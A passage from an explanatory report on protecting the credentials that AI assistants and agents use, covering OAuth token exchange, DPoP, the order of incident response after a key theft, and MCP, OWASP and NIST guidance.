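1. Tom logs in, and the assistant receives a token that works only with the assistant.
2. The assistant sends this token to the login server and requests one for reading invoices.
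3. The login server checks that the token is genuine and that the assistant may act for Tom in the invoice system.
4. It issues a short-lived token for the invoice system, which can name both Tom and the assistant.
5. The invoice system checks that the token is meant for it, applies Tom's rights and records both names.

A thief cannot use the first token in the invoice system or the second in the payroll system. The exchange also helps prevent a confused deputy, because the invoice system can apply Tom's rights instead of the assistant's. But the standard doesn't specify which exchanges the login server should allow, so a careless operator could let the assistant trade a narrow token for a broad one.

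An intruder who controls the assistant can exchange each user's token, but only after that user logs in. Exchanging tokens also adds a request to the login server for each new system, and both systems have to trust that server. That trust is harder to arrange if the invoice system belongs to another company.

### Tokens tied to their holder

RFC 9449 defines Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which makes an OAuth token usable only by a caller that can prove it has a particular private key:

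1. The assistant creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and can share the public one.
2. When it requests a token, it sends the public key and a short message signed with the private key.
3. The login server issues a token that contains a fingerprint of the public key.
4. For every request, the assistant signs a new message that gives the time, the address and a fingerprint of the token.
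5. The service checks the signature, and checks that the message matches both the token and the request.

A thief who copies only the token fails at the last step because he cannot sign a new message. NHI Mgmt Group's *DPoP sender-constrained tokens change the OAuth theft model* draws on an article by WorkOS, which sells login software. WorkOS promises in the article's title to make token theft "a non-event", but NHI Mgmt Group concludes more cautiously that companies now have to protect the private key and check the signed messages properly.

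DPoP would have helped Drift's customers only if the intruder on Salesloft's servers had been unable to copy the private keys too. A company can keep these keys in hardware that signs messages but never releases the key. An intruder could still request signatures while on the servers, but would lose access once the company removed him. The main drawback of DPoP is that the login server, the application and the service all have to support it.

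### What to do after a theft, and in what order

Suppose an intruder used a flaw in Harrow's assistant to copy its model key on 1 March, and Harrow installs the vendor's fix on 1 April. The fix stops anyone else from copying the key, but the model provider will still accept the copy the intruder has. He may also have used March to create an administrator account, which an update normally leaves in place. Harrow needs to do four things:

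1. **Close the route.** Install the fix or take the assistant offline, and block any account the intruder used. If Harrow entered new keys first, he might steal those too, as the intruder in the RAGFlow case could.
2. **Revoke and replace the credentials.** Harrow has to do this at the services that issued them. It should start with credentials that can create others, such as a gateway's master key.
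3. **Look for anything the intruder added.** This includes administrator accounts, keys, owners of service identities, approved applications and scheduled jobs.
4. **Review use at the connected services.** The logs should cover the whole period since the earliest possible date of the theft. If the intruder copied records that contained other passwords, Harrow has to replace those as well.

Harrow can revoke the old keys before it finishes the first step, but it must finish that step before it issues new ones. If the fix will take a day, it should revoke the old keys immediately and accept that the assistant will not work in the meantime. Harrow should also save copies of its logs before it deletes accounts or rebuilds a server, because it will need them for the last two steps.

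Replacing stolen keys can be useless if the intruder still has an administrator account, because he may be able to get the new keys the same way he got the old ones. The company behind LiteLLM did not finish replacing its keys in May 2026, and in October an attacker used a master key it had not revoked.

### Which controls have measured results

Researchers have evaluated brokers in small experiments, such as the CapSeal tests. The evidence for the other controls in this section comes mainly from expert judgment and particular breaches.

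That is less of a problem for the technical controls, because Harrow can test them itself. It can save a made-up key and check whether the key appears in the settings page's data. It can then change the address to a test server and see whether the key arrives there. To test DPoP, it can send a copied token from another computer and check that the service refuses it. These tests show whether a control works on the route Harrow tried, but another route may lack the check.

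Approvals, separate roles and alerts are harder to assess because they depend on how people behave. A test can show that the product waits for a second person's approval, but not whether that person will read the request when busy. A company could find out by occasionally submitting harmless but suspicious changes and counting how often someone approves them.

### Current guidance

Under the latest revision of MCP's rules, dated 28 July 2026, an MCP server must accept only tokens issued for its own use and must not pass them on to other services (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization*, 2026). Applications must not put tokens in a URL's query string. Login servers should issue short-lived tokens, but the rules set no specific lifetime.

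Authorization is optional in MCP, which weakens these requirements. For servers on the user's own machine, the specification recommends taking credentials from the environment, where other programs on the machine can read them. WorkOS reports that many developers still don't check whom a token is for, although this requirement is not new.

Under another rule, when an agent needs more permissions, its application requests them together with all those it requested before. This spares the user repeated approvals, but an agent that works for weeks could end up with a very broad token, which would be more valuable to a thief.

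The specification's list of standards does not include RFC 8693 or RFC 9449. *MCP's Auth Hardening*, by the network security vendor Tigera, points out that the specification also leaves agent identity, delegation and audit to the companies that use it.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranked identity and privilege abuse third in its December 2025 top ten for AI agents. Its 2025 list for MCP ranks poor token handling and exposed secrets first. The lists help a company decide which risks to look at, but the rankings don't measure how well any defence works against them.

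The most specific advice on tokens comes from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST (2026) published the final version of its guidelines, Interagency Report 8587, on 15 September. Mascellino lists the main points:

- Access tokens should last no more than an hour.
- Every token must name the service it is for, and services must reject tokens that do not.
- Nobody should write tokens to logs.
- Operators should replace signing keys at least every 90 days in high-impact systems and every year elsewhere.

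The guidelines are voluntary. They apply to tokens that AI agents use but leave out the wider risks of giving agents access. NIST and CISA are still writing guidance on those risks. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the two agencies and the National Security Agency also published ten voluntary practices in October for incidents involving rogue AI agents.

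NIST's work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) asked the public how companies should issue and revoke agents' keys, and how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. They proposed a demonstration project that would cover agents inside companies but not agents from untrusted outside sources.

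NIST's August post, which drew on the replies, recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials instead of a person's password, and matching each credential's lifetime to the agent's. For finer control, it points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that can describe a particular action. Harrow could use it to let an agent pay one invoice up to a set amount, whereas an ordinary scope might allow any payment. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October.

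According to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the February paper received more than 600 formal responses, and in November the demonstration was still only planned. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments and says a draft project description will follow.
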